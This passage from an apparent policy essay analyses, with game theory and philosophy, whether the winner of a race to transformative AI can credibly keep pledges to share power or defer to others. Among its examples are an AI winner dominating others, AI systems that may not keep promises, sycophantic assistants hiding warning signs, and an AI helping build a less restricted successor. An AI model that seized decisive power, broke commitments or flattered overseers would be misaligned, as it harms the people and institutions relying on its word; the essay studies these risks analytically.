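Farrell and Maskin therefore set a stricter condition than subgame perfection, which only requires that no single player would want to depart from the plan. They call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if the players can never reach a point where both would rather switch to another part of the same plan. The threat to cheat for ever fails this test because both players would rather return to the part where they cooperate. An agreement is strongly renegotiation-proof if, in addition, no other weakly renegotiation-proof agreement would ever be better for both. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently reached the weaker condition in the same year. Ray summarises their idea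 in *Dynamic Games*, writing that an agreement should never prescribe anything that "players would jointly wish to renegotiate".

Some punishments pass the test. Suppose that after A cheats, A has to cooperate for one period while B cheats, and then both go back to cooperating. A gets −1 during the punishment and B gets 3, so B doesn't want to cancel it. Cheating is now worth 3 − 0.9 + 16.2 = 18.3 to A, less than the 20 from staying honest. A will also accept the punishment, because it is worth 17 including the cooperation that follows, while refusing would only delay it by a period and leave A with 15.3.

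Farrell and Maskin show that, in general, players who care enough about the future can sustain an outcome if each of them can be punished in a way that leaves the offender below its promised payoff, even if it responds as well as it can, and the victim with at least what the agreement promised. Some games have no such punishment. In a variant of stone, paper, scissors that they describe, anything that lets the victim do well lets the offender do at least as well, so no cooperation survives.

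A winner could do penance too. In the earlier example, the winner pledged 40 per period in return for cooperation worth 60, and keeping the pledge was worth 200. If the winner breaks the pledge, it must pay 40 for one period and get no cooperation in return. Breaking the pledge is then worth 186, so the winner keeps it. With these numbers, one period of penance supports pledges of up to 54, the same maximum as a permanent boycott would support if everyone stuck to it. Being able to renegotiate therefore need not weaken a pledge, as long as the others are better off taking the money and withholding their cooperation.

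That may not be true of an AI winner. If the winner has become the main supplier of medicines, energy and software, the others would lose a great deal by refusing to trade, and they would be the first to suggest ending the boycott. They could keep trading and demand a fine instead, but the winner would have no reason to pay it if it already had their trade. The others may therefore lose a credible punishment while the winner still needs them, because they need the winner more. Miller and Watson, who model both the negotiations and what happens when they break down, likewise find that how much cooperation players can sustain depends critically on their relative bargaining power.

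### Do people really forgive so easily?

The theory assumes that people disregard a breach whenever both sides would profit. Farrell and Maskin acknowledge that this assumption is delicate. If the past never mattered, no threat would work. Other theorists give more weight to the original agreement. Asheim, whose work they discuss, supposes that any player can insist on returning to it at any time. A cheater who proposes to disregard the breach then takes a risk, because the victim can pretend to agree, cheat in return and invoke the original agreement to escape punishment.

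Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested the theory in a laboratory. Pairs of subjects acted as firms choosing a low, medium or high price in each of two periods. If both chose high in the first period, each earned 60, but a player who undercut the other by choosing medium earned 114. In the second period, each earned 120 if both chose high and 30 if both chose low. A player could thus gain 54 by cheating, but if the victim responded with a low price, both would lose 90. The theory predicts that if the two could talk between the periods, they would always settle on the high price, so the threat of a low price would deter nobody.

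Instead, players colluded more when they could talk between periods than when they could talk only at the start, and their cooperation never declined. They imposed only light financial punishments on cheaters, as the theory predicts, but they also scolded them often and enthusiastically. Cooper and Kühn think this scolding deterred cheating.

I think this supports the logic of renegotiation-proofness more than it first appears to. A telling-off hurts the offender but not the victim, so the victim has no reason to cancel it. Still, the subjects were equals playing for modest sums, whereas a winner surrounded by loyal staff and AI systems might seldom have to listen to the people it had let down.

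### Who should collect the penalty?

Parties who want a strong penalty may choose one that destroys something valuable, but both then have a reason to cancel it after a breach. Suppose a winner and a partner agree to shut down a data centre they share if the winner breaks its pledge. The shutdown would cost the winner 30 and the partner 10, while breaking the pledge would gain the winner 20. The penalty would deter a breach if the winner expected it to be carried out. After a breach, however, the two can save a total of 40 by leaving the data centre running. If they divide the saving equally, the winner pays the partner 10 out of its gain of 20 and comes out 10 ahead. Expecting this, the winner breaks the pledge.

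Now suppose that the winner must instead pay 30 to a group of poor countries, and that only those countries can waive the payment. They would lose 30 by waiving it, and the winner would save only 30, so the two sides have nothing to gain from a deal. The winner would therefore lose 10 overall by breaking the pledge. This penalty is stronger because the countries that must agree to cancel it would profit if it were enforced, whereas the partner would lose if the earlier penalty were enforced.

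However, the countries must be able to collect the money. If they have only a 50% chance of getting it, their claim is worth 15 to them and they may settle for about that much, and breaking the pledge would then be profitable again. Putting the money beyond the winner's reach in advance would avoid this by making the penalty automatic.

Much the same problem arises when two parties make a contract to influence a third. *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) considers a firm that tries to deter a competitor by signing a contract with its workers that would make it respond aggressively if the competitor entered the market. But once the competitor has entered, the firm and its workers can rewrite the contract to suit themselves. The competitor foresees this, so the contract does not deter it, at least if the firm and its workers have the same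 information. An AI company that capped its investors' profits to reassure the public would face the same doubt. If the cap ever began to bind, the company and the investors might both want to remove it, and the public could not vote against the change unless it had already been given that right.

### Spreading the power to say no

A single outsider can be bribed or frightened, which is a reason to require the consent of many. Companies face a similar choice when they borrow. Bolton and Scharfstein (1996), in *Optimal Debt Structure and the Number of Creditors*, study how many lenders a company should have, given that it may stop paying and ask for easier terms. A manager who could repay but would rather not will find it cheaper to win over one lender than several, so having several deters this kind of default. But some companies default through no fault of their manager, and several lenders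 may then fail to agree on a rescue that would have benefited them all.

Other work on corporate debt supports the idea that renegotiation is harder with more parties. In the setting Lehar analyses, a company's owners always reach a deal with a single creditor, but failure becomes more likely as the number of creditors grows. *The Design of Corporate Debt Structure and Bankruptcy* (2010) cites studies of real negotiations that found substantial friction, which increased with the number of creditors. One important reason is that individual creditors hold out for better terms.

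A hypothetical example shows both the protection and its drawback. Ten countries hold the right to approve changes to a winner's pledge. Each decides independently, with a 90% chance of approving a useful change, such as replacing money with medicines during an epidemic, and a 30% chance of giving in to a harmful one.

| Consent needed | Chance that a useful change passes | Chance that a harmful change passes |
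|---|---|---|
| One country, chosen in advance | 90% | 30% |
| Seven of the ten | 99% | 1% |
| All ten | 35% | Below 0.001% |

Requiring unanimity blocks almost every harmful change, but also about two-thirds of useful ones. A pledge about transformative AI is likely to need revising, because the people making it cannot know what the technology will do. Requiring votes from seven of the ten countries therefore looks much better, though the advantage depends on the countries deciding independently. If the winner can threaten all ten at once, they may all give in.

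The winner may also be able to win over other countries one at a time. Ray's summary of a 2006 paper with Garance Genicot describes a principal who offers contracts to several agents, each of whom has better alternatives when more of the others remain uncontracted. The agents cannot keep their best outcome, even though the model rules out coordination failures. An alliance against an AI winner could break up in the same way, with each country that signs a separate agreement weakening the rest until the last few have little choice but to sign.

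Creditors hold out because when some lenders forgive part of a debt, the company can more easily repay the others, so each lender would like to be the last to concede. Requiring many parties to consent therefore protects a pledge best if each concession strengthens those who have not yet conceded. One way to stop the winner from dividing the parties is to forbid separate deals, so that a country can vote on changing the whole pledge but cannot sell its own share.

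Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions are adequate for more than two players, because some players could make a new deal without the rest. Ali and Liu (2026) have since developed a framework for repeated dealings in which groups can defect together, and they identify settings where future rewards and punishments deter groups from doing so.

### When nobody stands above the powerful

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if people have clear rights and can bargain without cost, they will agree on the arrangement that creates the most value, whoever held the rights at first. A factory will pay its neighbours to put up with its smoke, or they will pay it to stop, depending on which is cheaper. By this reasoning, a winner whose rule wasted other people's talents could sell them their freedom at a price that left everyone better off.

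Acemoglu (2003), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, explains why politics does not work like this. Unlike the factory and its neighbours, a ruler's subjects can't rely on a court to enforce a deal with the ruler. Those who hold power cannot commit not to use it later, and if they give it up in return for a promised reward, the new holders of power cannot commit to provide that reward.

In the last row of the bargaining table, the winner gets 90 by ruling alone, and free cooperation would produce 100, so both sides would gain from a deal that gave the winner 95 and the others 5. But if the others have to work first, the winner can keep all 100 once they have finished. They expect this and do not work. The winner could instead hand over control of its AI in return for a yearly payment of 95, but the others would then have the power and no reason to pay. So the winner stays in control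 with 90, the others get nothing, and the 10 units that cooperation would have added are never produced. The 5 that the others got in the table depended on Nash's assumption that both sides would carry out whatever they agreed.

*The Political Coase Theorem* describes a laboratory experiment that gives this explanation some support. Groups achieved better outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves, even when using them required redistributing political power. A winner who wanted the missing 10 units might likewise have to give up some of its power irreversibly, to a body strong enough to hold both sides to the bargain. Such a body would be easiest to set up before the race ends, while the eventual winner still has something to fear.

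## Changed incentives, changed values and changed decision-makers

The analysis so far assumes that the winner wants the same things after the race as before it, and breaks its pledge only because doing so has become the better way to get them. But winning could change what the winner wants, or someone who never made the pledge could take over. A penalty that would deter the original winner may have no effect in either case.

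A founder who promises that her company will give away half its profits from transformative AI could later break that promise through strategic reneging or value drift, or it could fail through succession. In strategic reneging, she always wanted the money and keeps it once nobody can make her pay. In value drift, she meant to give it away, but years of running the world's most powerful organisation have persuaded her that she would spend it better than anyone else. In succession, she has retired or lost a boardroom fight, and the decision falls to a new chief executive who had no part in the promise. The successor could also be a government that takes control of the company, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its AI suggests that officials may not accept a developer's limits.

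### Plans that a later self will not follow

People abandon plans even when everything turns out as they expected. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) argues that someone who makes the best plan for the coming years, and is free to reconsider it later, will usually not follow it if the weight they give to a benefit depends on how far away it is.

Suppose a donor gives costs and benefits a weight of 1 if they come now, 0.6 if they come next year and 0.5 if they come the year after. A gift would cost her 100 next year and bring her satisfaction worth 150 a year later. Today the cost weighs 60 and the satisfaction 75, so she plans to give. Next year the cost will be immediate and weigh 100, while the satisfaction will still be a year away and weigh only 90. She will then postpone the gift for another year, when the same thing will happen again. A company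 that sincerely intends to share its wealth "once things settle down" could keep postponing indefinitely in the same way.

Strotz showed that the problem disappears only if people discount the future at a constant rate, as the winner does in the formula T ≤ δL. If the donor gave next year a weight of 0.6 and the year after 0.36, the gift would look like a bad idea from the start, and she would never plan it. Her conflict is entirely between what she wants now and what she will want next year. Unlike the government on the flood plain, she has no settlers trying to guess what she will do.

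A person who foresees this can precommit, by making the gift irrevocable or arranging a penalty for backing out, or she can plan consistently, by choosing the best plan among those she will actually follow. A consistent planner who expects to part with only a tenth of her profits promises a tenth. Strotz concluded that people don't precommit more often because they are too unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open. An AI company has unusually good reasons to be unsure of both, but a company that plans to cheat can give the same reasons for refusing to bind itself.

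### The nobleman's wife

In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) describes a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs her. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes the 1984 version, in which he calls the man who would then ask for her consent his "corrupted later self".

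In middle age the husband does ask. Someone who has received a promise can normally release the person who made it, provided his judgment is sound, and the husband's is. But Parfit thinks that a person's identity over time, like a nation's, consists of continuities that come in degrees, such as those of memory, intention and character. If these have become weak enough, the wife may reasonably believe that she made her promise to a young man who no longer exists, and that nobody can now release her from it.

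This helps people who want to hold a changed winner to its pledge, but it also gives the winner an excuse. If the founder has become a different self, perhaps she never promised anything. Parfit accepts that it is plausible that one can bind only one's present self. Beck uses this to object to the story. If one self cannot bind another, the young man had no right to sign away land that would belong to his later self. The wife has probably changed a good deal in twenty years too, so her own promise may have lapsed.

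Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, replies to Parfit that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as the same agent over time, whatever the metaphysics. An AI winner has a further reason to do so, because it may owe its position to engineers who joined the company and rivals who held back because they believed its pledge. A winner that keeps the lead but disowns the pledge is like an heir who takes an estate and refuses to pay its debts. This argument answers Beck's objection for a winner that needed the pledge to win, but not for one that would have won anyway.

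The nobleman's arrangement has the same weakness as the agreement to shut down a shared data centre, because husband and wife would both be richer if they cancelled it. He would have done better to give the peasants the veto.

### Power shifts and type shifts

Patell and Guest describe two obstacles for a government that wants to reassure its rivals before it obtains a decisive strategic advantage. The power-shift problem is that the government's present conduct reveals little about what it would do with far more power, and penalties that seem large today may be trivial once it has that power. The type-shift problem is that the government's goals may change. In game theory, a player's "type" is a characteristic that others cannot observe, here how much the government would want to use its advantage against its rivals. Standard models treat type as fixed, but officials change their minds and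 new officials replace them, so a type shift can be either value drift or succession.

Their formal model of type shifts is short. State A has signalled that it will show restraint, and State B must decide whether to attack before A becomes too strong. War would cost B an amount c, and domination by A would cost it a larger amount, V_B. Suppose there is a probability p that A turns aggressive by the time it has the advantage, and then uses it. If B does not attack, it expects to lose pV_B, so it holds back only if

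**p ≤ c/V_B.**

If B would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it can tolerate a risk of up to 20%. If the chance of A turning aggressive is 3% a year, the total risk is 19% after seven years and 22% after eight. B would therefore trust a promise about AI that is five years away but not ten, even if it never doubted the sincerity of A's present leaders. The limit is higher if war would be more damaging, and war with a nuclear-armed A would be very damaging. The model leaves out the possibility that an aggressive government becomes less aggressive, which would also make B more willing to wait.

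A large enough penalty would restrain even a government that became aggressive, but whoever sets the penalty has to guess how aggressive a future government might become. A penalty of 50 deters leaders who value domination at 40, but fails if they or their successors come to value it at 80. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and maintaining regular diplomacy so that rivals can watch for signs of change. Both would help a little, though the officials would have earned their record when they had much less power.

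### Matching the precaution to the failure

Penalties work best against strategic reneging, because others know roughly what the winner wants and can set a penalty that outweighs it. If the winner's values might drift, it is safer to leave the winner nothing to decide. If the founder irrevocably puts half her shares into an independent charity before the race is over, it no longer matters whether she remains generous. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) supports doing this early. It models bargaining between people and increasingly capable AI systems, and concludes that a commitment device is most likely to work if the parties set it up while the weaker side still has leverage. The weaker side will also get better terms if it negotiates early, since the terms themselves have to be bargained over.

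A completed transfer also survives a change of leader. Strotz imagined a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the income of an estate each year, knowing he will soon die and the next brother will take over. The head of the family can set up an irrevocable trust or be extra generous to his favourites while still in charge. But nobody can deliver ten years of restraint in advance, so a pledge not to dominate others can survive succession only if it binds whoever holds the office.

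Penalties often target a person instead. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* examines a strategy in which countries refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated, but only while that leader stays in office. This gives citizens a reason to remove the leader. Used against a company, the strategy could make cheating profitable. In the earlier example, keeping a pledge of 40 per period in return for cooperation worth 60 was worth 200 to the winner. Suppose the chief executive breaks the pledge, the others stop cooperating for one period, and the board then appoints a new chief who resumes the payments and regains the cooperation. The company receives 60, then nothing, then a relationship with a present value of 162. The total is 222, which is 22 more than it would get by keeping the pledge, and it can spend part of that gain on the old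 chief's severance pay. The one-period penance described earlier would remove the gain, as long as the company owed it regardless of who was in charge.

Evidence from relations between states suggests that institutions can make succession less dangerous. McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, found that trade stays fairly constant when democracies change leaders and declines when autocracies do. This counts against a worry raised by Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, that democracies might be unreliable partners because they replace their leaders so often. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, offer an explanation. New leaders who represent different interests may want new policies, but the way democracies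 choose leaders and make decisions gives them less incentive and less opportunity to change course. Trade is a much smaller temptation than world domination, so this is only modest support for trusting a democratic winner. It is even weaker support for trusting a company whose founder controls the board, because a new leader there may need hardly anyone's agreement to change course.

Rules for an office also have to anticipate what the office will be able to do. Patell and Guest propose giving the US Congress more say over the first use of force, and they point out a problem with a 2014 bill. It defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is likely to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end the same day, in which case the definition would not cover it.

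An AI model that refuses to help its government dominate other countries might still help to build a successor that will not refuse. To prevent this, each generation would have to pass the restriction on to the next. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone yet knows how to do this. They also warn that developers need to be able to correct an AI system's goals, and that a technique for passing on restrictions could make bad principles permanent.

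### Has the winner learned something or been corrupted?

Sometimes the winner should break its promise. Suppose it has pledged to share its best models with every government, and then discovers that they make it easy to design a deadly virus. People who had made the pledge impossible to revise would regret doing so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that advanced AI could allow irrevocable commitments, and that people might alter their own minds to make their beliefs harder to change. These measures would stop value drift, but they would also preserve any mistakes in the original promise.

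But a corrupted winner may be just as sincere. Its advisers may not help, especially if they are AI systems that flatter it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that sycophantic assistants can hide the signs that would otherwise lead users to correct course.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI systems, draws on the example of Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. It recommends generally allowing revision but refusing it to someone whom the situation has predictably captured. By this standard, a winner who concludes that it should keep its power deserves little trust, because everyone expected power to have that effect. The conclusion could still be correct, but Parfit (1984) argues in discussing evolution that having an attitude is no evidence that it is justified if we would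 have had it either way, and the same reasoning applies here. The discovery about the virus is different because the winner can show the virus to others.

Another approach is to judge a decision by how it will look afterwards. The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed a "No-Regret" condition: roughly, a person should stick to an intention if they will later be glad they did. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, rejects Bratman's version but also explains commitment through a later self who looks back on both the intention and the act. Relying on hindsight works well for smokers because their cravings pass. It may not work for a winner corrupted by power, which might never lose that power and could remain satisfied with breaking its promise for the rest of its life.

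A better test follows from Hinchman's main argument. The philosopher David Velleman claimed that people who promise to cooperate while planning to cheat cannot make stable sense of what they are doing, because the plan collapses as soon as they imagine the other side seeing through it. Hinchman replies that they need only imagine explaining it to an accomplice, who would understand it. A winner that wants to revise its pledge should therefore have to justify the change to the people who would lose by it, not only to its own staff. If the reasons are too dangerous to publish, it could show them to inspectors those people have chosen.

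A winner's claim to have found a flaw in its promise is more suspect if it also wants to keep what it promised to give up. If it believes that the governments it promised to pay would waste the money, it can offer the same amount to another cause that those governments choose.

Others can then vote on the change. Suppose that only one request in four is justified, and that each country approves 90% of good changes and 30% of bad ones, as in the earlier example. Half of the changes approved by a single country will be bad, compared with about 3% if seven out of ten countries must agree. This calculation assumes that the countries judge independently, which they might not do if they all consulted the winner's AI. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports experiments in which short conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral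 values. These shifts lasted, whereas those caused by conforming to other people typically fade within about three days.

Delaying changes to a pledge would also help. Strotz trusted people to make binding decisions about their own future if the decisions took effect a couple of years later, because the decisions to worry about are those that bring an immediate reward. If a revised pledge took effect only after five years, the winner would have to keep the old one until then, and someone else might be in charge by the time anyone profited from the change.

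These precautions work least well for a pledge to accept the outcome of a shared deliberation. A winner who thinks the deliberation is going wrong cannot substitute an equal sacrifice, because it promised to give up the final decision itself. It can argue, publish its evidence and ask for more time. But if it overrules the others, it has broken its promise even if it is right, since a promise to defer to them is useful only when the winner disagrees.

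## Whether a sincere winner can be trusted, and can prove it

A winner that wants to do what it promised does not need to be forced to. In the condition T ≤ δL, T is what the winner thinks it would lose by keeping its pledge. If it would rather live in a world that many people had shaped than in one it had designed alone, T is zero or less, and it will keep a pledge of shared deliberation even if others can withhold nothing from the winner. Unlike outside leverage, this motive need not shrink as the winner's lead grows.

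Partial sincerity also helps. Suppose keeping a pledge feels like a loss of 40 per period to a selfish winner, but only 10 to a more generous one because it is pleased to see others benefit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the selfish winner keeps the pledge only if others' cooperation is worth at least about 44 per period, while the generous one keeps it if that cooperation is worth at least about 11.

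Some people keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them and nobody could punish them. They may want the promised result or care about keeping their word, and which it is matters when the promise is to defer to others. A founder who favours shared deliberation because she expects everyone to come round to her views may lose interest when they don't, whereas one who cares about her word would let them decide anyway. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping the promise would then be rational, and even about whether a clear-headed person could intend in advance to keep it.

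### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention, and the money will reach her account hours before she is due to drink. She is then free to change her mind.

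She would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But she knows that by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. Since she can see that she will have no reason to drink, she cannot now intend to, even if she keeps telling herself that she will. The contract also forbids her to create an outside reason, such as by hiring someone to kill her if she doesn't drink. Kavka concluded that intentions are "only partly volitional". People's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe.

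A developer that wants its rivals to hold back may be in the same position. If it knows that it will gain nothing by sharing after the race, it may be unable to sincerely intend to share, even if it wants to form that intention. The puzzle doesn't arise for a developer that cares about the people it would share with, because it will still have a reason to share after it wins. And no contract forbids a real developer from arranging outside penalties for not sharing while it still can.

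### Returning a neighbour's help

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) argues that it would be rational to drink the toxin. Its main example, adapted from David Hume, concerns two farmers. One farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together than alone. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his own harvest is in, he gains nothing by helping his neighbour. If at each moment he does whatever is best for him from then on, his neighbour will expect no help in return and refuse to help him, and each will harvest alone.

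If the first farmer is a poor liar and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, the farmer can get help only if he really would return it. Gauthier therefore judged a way of making decisions by all its effects, including the offers it allows a person to make, rather than judging each act only by its own effects. On this view, the farmer should return the help. An assurance is worth keeping if, when it falls due, the person expects to end up better off by keeping it than if they had never given it. A person is free to break an assurance that fails this test.

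We can apply the test to an AI race with invented numbers. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a developer, and that it would expect only 30 from an open race. Its pledge persuades its rivals to hold back, and it wins. If it promised to give away 50, it should keep its word, because the 50 it has left is more than the 30 it expected from an open race. If it promised 80, it would have only 20 left, so it may break its word under the test, and rivals who know this won't believe the pledge. A developer that would have won the full 100 without any pledge need not keep a pledge of any size. The test therefore supports a pledge only up to the amount the developer gained by making it.

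The same reasoning is less useful to those who want to punish a winner. Gauthier found that a threat made on its own usually fails his test, because people who carry out a failed threat normally end up worse off than if they had never made it. An example would be a threat of a boycott that would hurt the boycotters.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replied that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. He imagined two men on a desert island, one of whom has a bomb and plans to enslave the other with threats. The other man therefore trains himself to ignore all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the man with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit argued that it would be absurd for the other man to refuse and die merely because ignoring threats had seemed a useful habit. Gauthier revised his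 theory to avoid this result, but Parfit changed the story so that the habit had once saved the threatened man's life, and the revised theory still implied that he should refuse.

Being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating a promise. It doesn't necessarily help when the promise falls due, though it may if they are also negotiating something new at that point. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage may never need to negotiate again. Parfit added that people would do even better to seem trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat. Gauthier replied that others would detect the pretence too easily.

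How easy would a developer have to be to see through? In the example above, suppose that rivals judge its sincerity correctly with probability q. A developer that really would give away 50 ends up with 50 if they believe it and 30 if they don't. A cheat gets 100 if they believe it and 30 if they don't. Honesty is the better policy if

50q + 30(1 − q) > 100(1 − q) + 30q,

which requires q to be above about 0.78. If rivals are right only 60% of the time, an honest developer can expect 42 and a cheat 58. A more generous pledge requires better judges, and if the developer promises 60 instead of 50, they must be right more than 87.5% of the time. A company can train its spokespeople to sound sincere, although its plans may also leak, since many employees have to know about them.

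Rivals care more about whether the winner will keep its word than about whether doing so is rational. Even if Parfit is right about rationality, the winner might still share out of habit or conscience. However, his argument would appeal to a winner looking for a justification to stop sharing.

### Can conscience do the work?

*If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) argues that a conscience can benefit even a selfish person. Someone who blushes when lying may suffer for it at the time, but being known as a blusher helps in situations that require trust. Frank developed the idea in a book, *Passions Within Reason*. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises the book's main proposal that emotions act as commitment devices. Guilt restrains people from cheating even when they calculate that they would gain from it, and anger makes them punish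 cheats however much they lose by doing so. Anger could therefore stop the victims of a broken pledge from forgiving the winner as soon as a new deal looked profitable.

Krumhuber et al. (2007) point out that wherever people can gain by exploiting trust, some will try to simulate moral emotions, and that a smile is easy to put on. *Emotions as strategic signals*, a review article, raises a more fundamental objection to Frank's theory, arguing that it has to rely on Gauthier's account of rational choice, which other critics have already seriously undermined. Part of this criticism may not apply to guilt, because a person who would feel terrible about cheating has an ordinary reason not to cheat, but that does not explain how strangers can identify such a person.

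Power may also weaken a conscience. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online companion to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a standard explanation of human honour. A good reputation brings benefits only in the distant future, so a general distaste for cheating evolved more easily than honesty limited to cases where reputation was at stake. This would explain why people keep some promises that do them no good. But honour has often failed when one side was much stronger, and many people who rose to power betrayed backers they no longer needed.

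A founder's successor also may not share her guilt about breaking a promise. If she leaves the decision to an AI system, the system may have nothing like human honour. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that evolution found honour as a shortcut, and that training is unlikely to reproduce it.

### Promises that depend on a prediction

Logical decision theories, the best known of which is functional decision theory, give a reason to keep promises that doesn't depend on conscience. Under these theories, people should choose as if they were deciding what their way of thinking will produce everywhere, including in the mind of anyone who predicts them accurately. In a standard example, a man is stranded in a desert, and a driver who is very good at reading faces will rescue him only if she predicts that he will pay her when they reach town. Paying gains him nothing once they arrive, but if he were someone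 who would refuse, she would have left him in the desert, so under these theories he should pay. By the same reasoning, a winner should share if its rivals held back because they had correctly predicted that it would share.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tested a version of this idea with programs that could read one another's code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. They need no court or second round to enforce cooperation, because a program that would defect against FairBot cannot get FairBot to cooperate.

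People cannot inspect each other in this way. *If Anyone Builds It* compares the problem to buying a used car from someone who can tell how much the customer knows. The dealer may be honest with mechanics, who would spot a broken car, and cheat everyone else. A winner who reasoned like this would keep only the promises it had made to people who could tell whether it would keep them. If its rivals held back because they had a vague good impression of it, or would have held back anyway, the winner has no reason under the theory to share.

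A human leader may also be unable to bind herself before she wins, because her resolution does not determine her later actions the way FairBot's code determines what it will do. She can resolve to share and still find after the race that she has no incentive to, and someone else may be in charge by then. If she suspects this beforehand, she will be less inclined to slow down for the sake of a mutual promise.

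It is also unclear which earlier moment should count. For the man in the desert, it is clearly the moment when the driver judged him. But a developer may have made several pledges over ten years, some when it was desperate for support and some when it was nearly certain to win. The theory may recommend sharing when applied from one of these moments but not from another.

### Four ways to signal restraint

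A winner that really would keep its word still has to convince others. To study this, Patell and Guest adapted games that Fearon and another political scientist, Robert Powell, had used to analyse conflicts between states. The games involve the same State A and State B as their model of type shifts, but A's type is now fixed. A restrained A gains nothing by dominating B, while an aggressive A gains V_D. A knows which it is, but B knows only the odds. The game has three steps:

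1. A chooses a signal of size m.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side c.
3. If there is no war, A obtains its advantage. It can dominate B, which costs B a larger amount, V_B, or leave B alone, in which case both score zero, apart from any signalling costs.

The four versions of the game differ in when A has to pay m.

| Signal | When A pays | Example |
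|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it dominates B | A public promise that A would lose its reputation by breaking |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems follow published rules |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A yearly budget for the same research |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost if it leaves B alone | A deposit that A forfeits by attacking |

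Suppose V_D is 80 and, as before, c is 20 and V_B is 100. If A tries to prove its good intentions with a sunk cost, a restrained A will pay up to 20, the amount it saves by avoiding war. An aggressive A will pay up to 100, because it avoids the war and also gets to dominate B. Any expense large enough to deter an aggressive A would therefore also deter a restrained one. Paying in instalments fails for the same reason. The expense doesn't change an aggressive A's behaviour either, because after paying, it still does better by dominating B.

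Tying hands can change its behaviour. Working backwards from the last step, an aggressive A gets 80 − m if it dominates B and zero if it does not. A penalty of 50 would leave it with a gain of 30, so it would go ahead. It holds back only if

**m ≥ V_D,**

which here means a penalty of at least 80. If the penalty is that large, both kinds of A make the promise, B does not attack, and both keep their word.

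But B still doesn't learn which kind of A it is dealing with. Suppose only a restrained A made the promise, so B trusted anyone who made it and attacked anyone who didn't. An aggressive A would then make the promise too, because it would lose 20 in a war if it stayed silent but could get at least zero if it promised. The penalty works by making A's character irrelevant, and a sincere A gets no extra trust. If the penalty is too small, B has to rely on its initial belief about A and, as in the type-shift model, will tolerate at most a 20% chance that A is aggressive.

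Damage to a winner's reputation probably isn't a large enough penalty for breaking a promise. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei which concluded that the political cost of breaking a promise can make an assurance credible. But they doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. A dominant country might not care much what foreigners thought either. By ruling as a tyrant it would lose the chance to be widely admired, but they doubt that this would be enough to deter it.

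A reducible cost must also be at least V_D. Its advantage is that A has already handed over the stake, for example by putting valuable assets in escrow, so B doesn't have to rely on voters or foreign governments to punish A later.

In one variant, a restrained A can prove what it is. Suppose an aggressive A believes that if it leaves its advantage unused, B will catch up and become dangerous, at a cost of r. A restrained A has no such fear. If r is at least 20 and the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 100 (V_D + c), an aggressive A would rather fight at once than make the promise, whether it then kept it or broke it. Only a restrained A makes the promise, so B can trust it. This proof works only if an aggressive A prefers fighting at once to waiting. Even under this assumption, sunk and instalment costs cannot separate the two types.

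Frank's blush avoids the problem because people blush only when they lie. With the numbers used here, a comparable signal would have to reduce a restrained A's payoff by less than 20 and an aggressive A's by more than 100. A government with nothing to hide would lose little by opening its internal plans to foreign inspectors, but an aggressive government could pass the same inspection by not writing its plans down until it had won.

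Experiments also give some reason to doubt costly signals. The research group LEVYNA ran three studies of commitment signals with more than 2,200 people. When participants had to decide quickly, costly signals separated cooperative people from selfish ones more clearly, but did not consistently predict who would cooperate later. When they had more time, cooperative people tended to choose cheap signals, which more reliably predicted how they behaved in a game about contributing to a common good. These results may not apply to the winner of an AI race, since the participants were not heads of government and none stood to gain lasting power by cheating.

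### Why disbelief can lead to war

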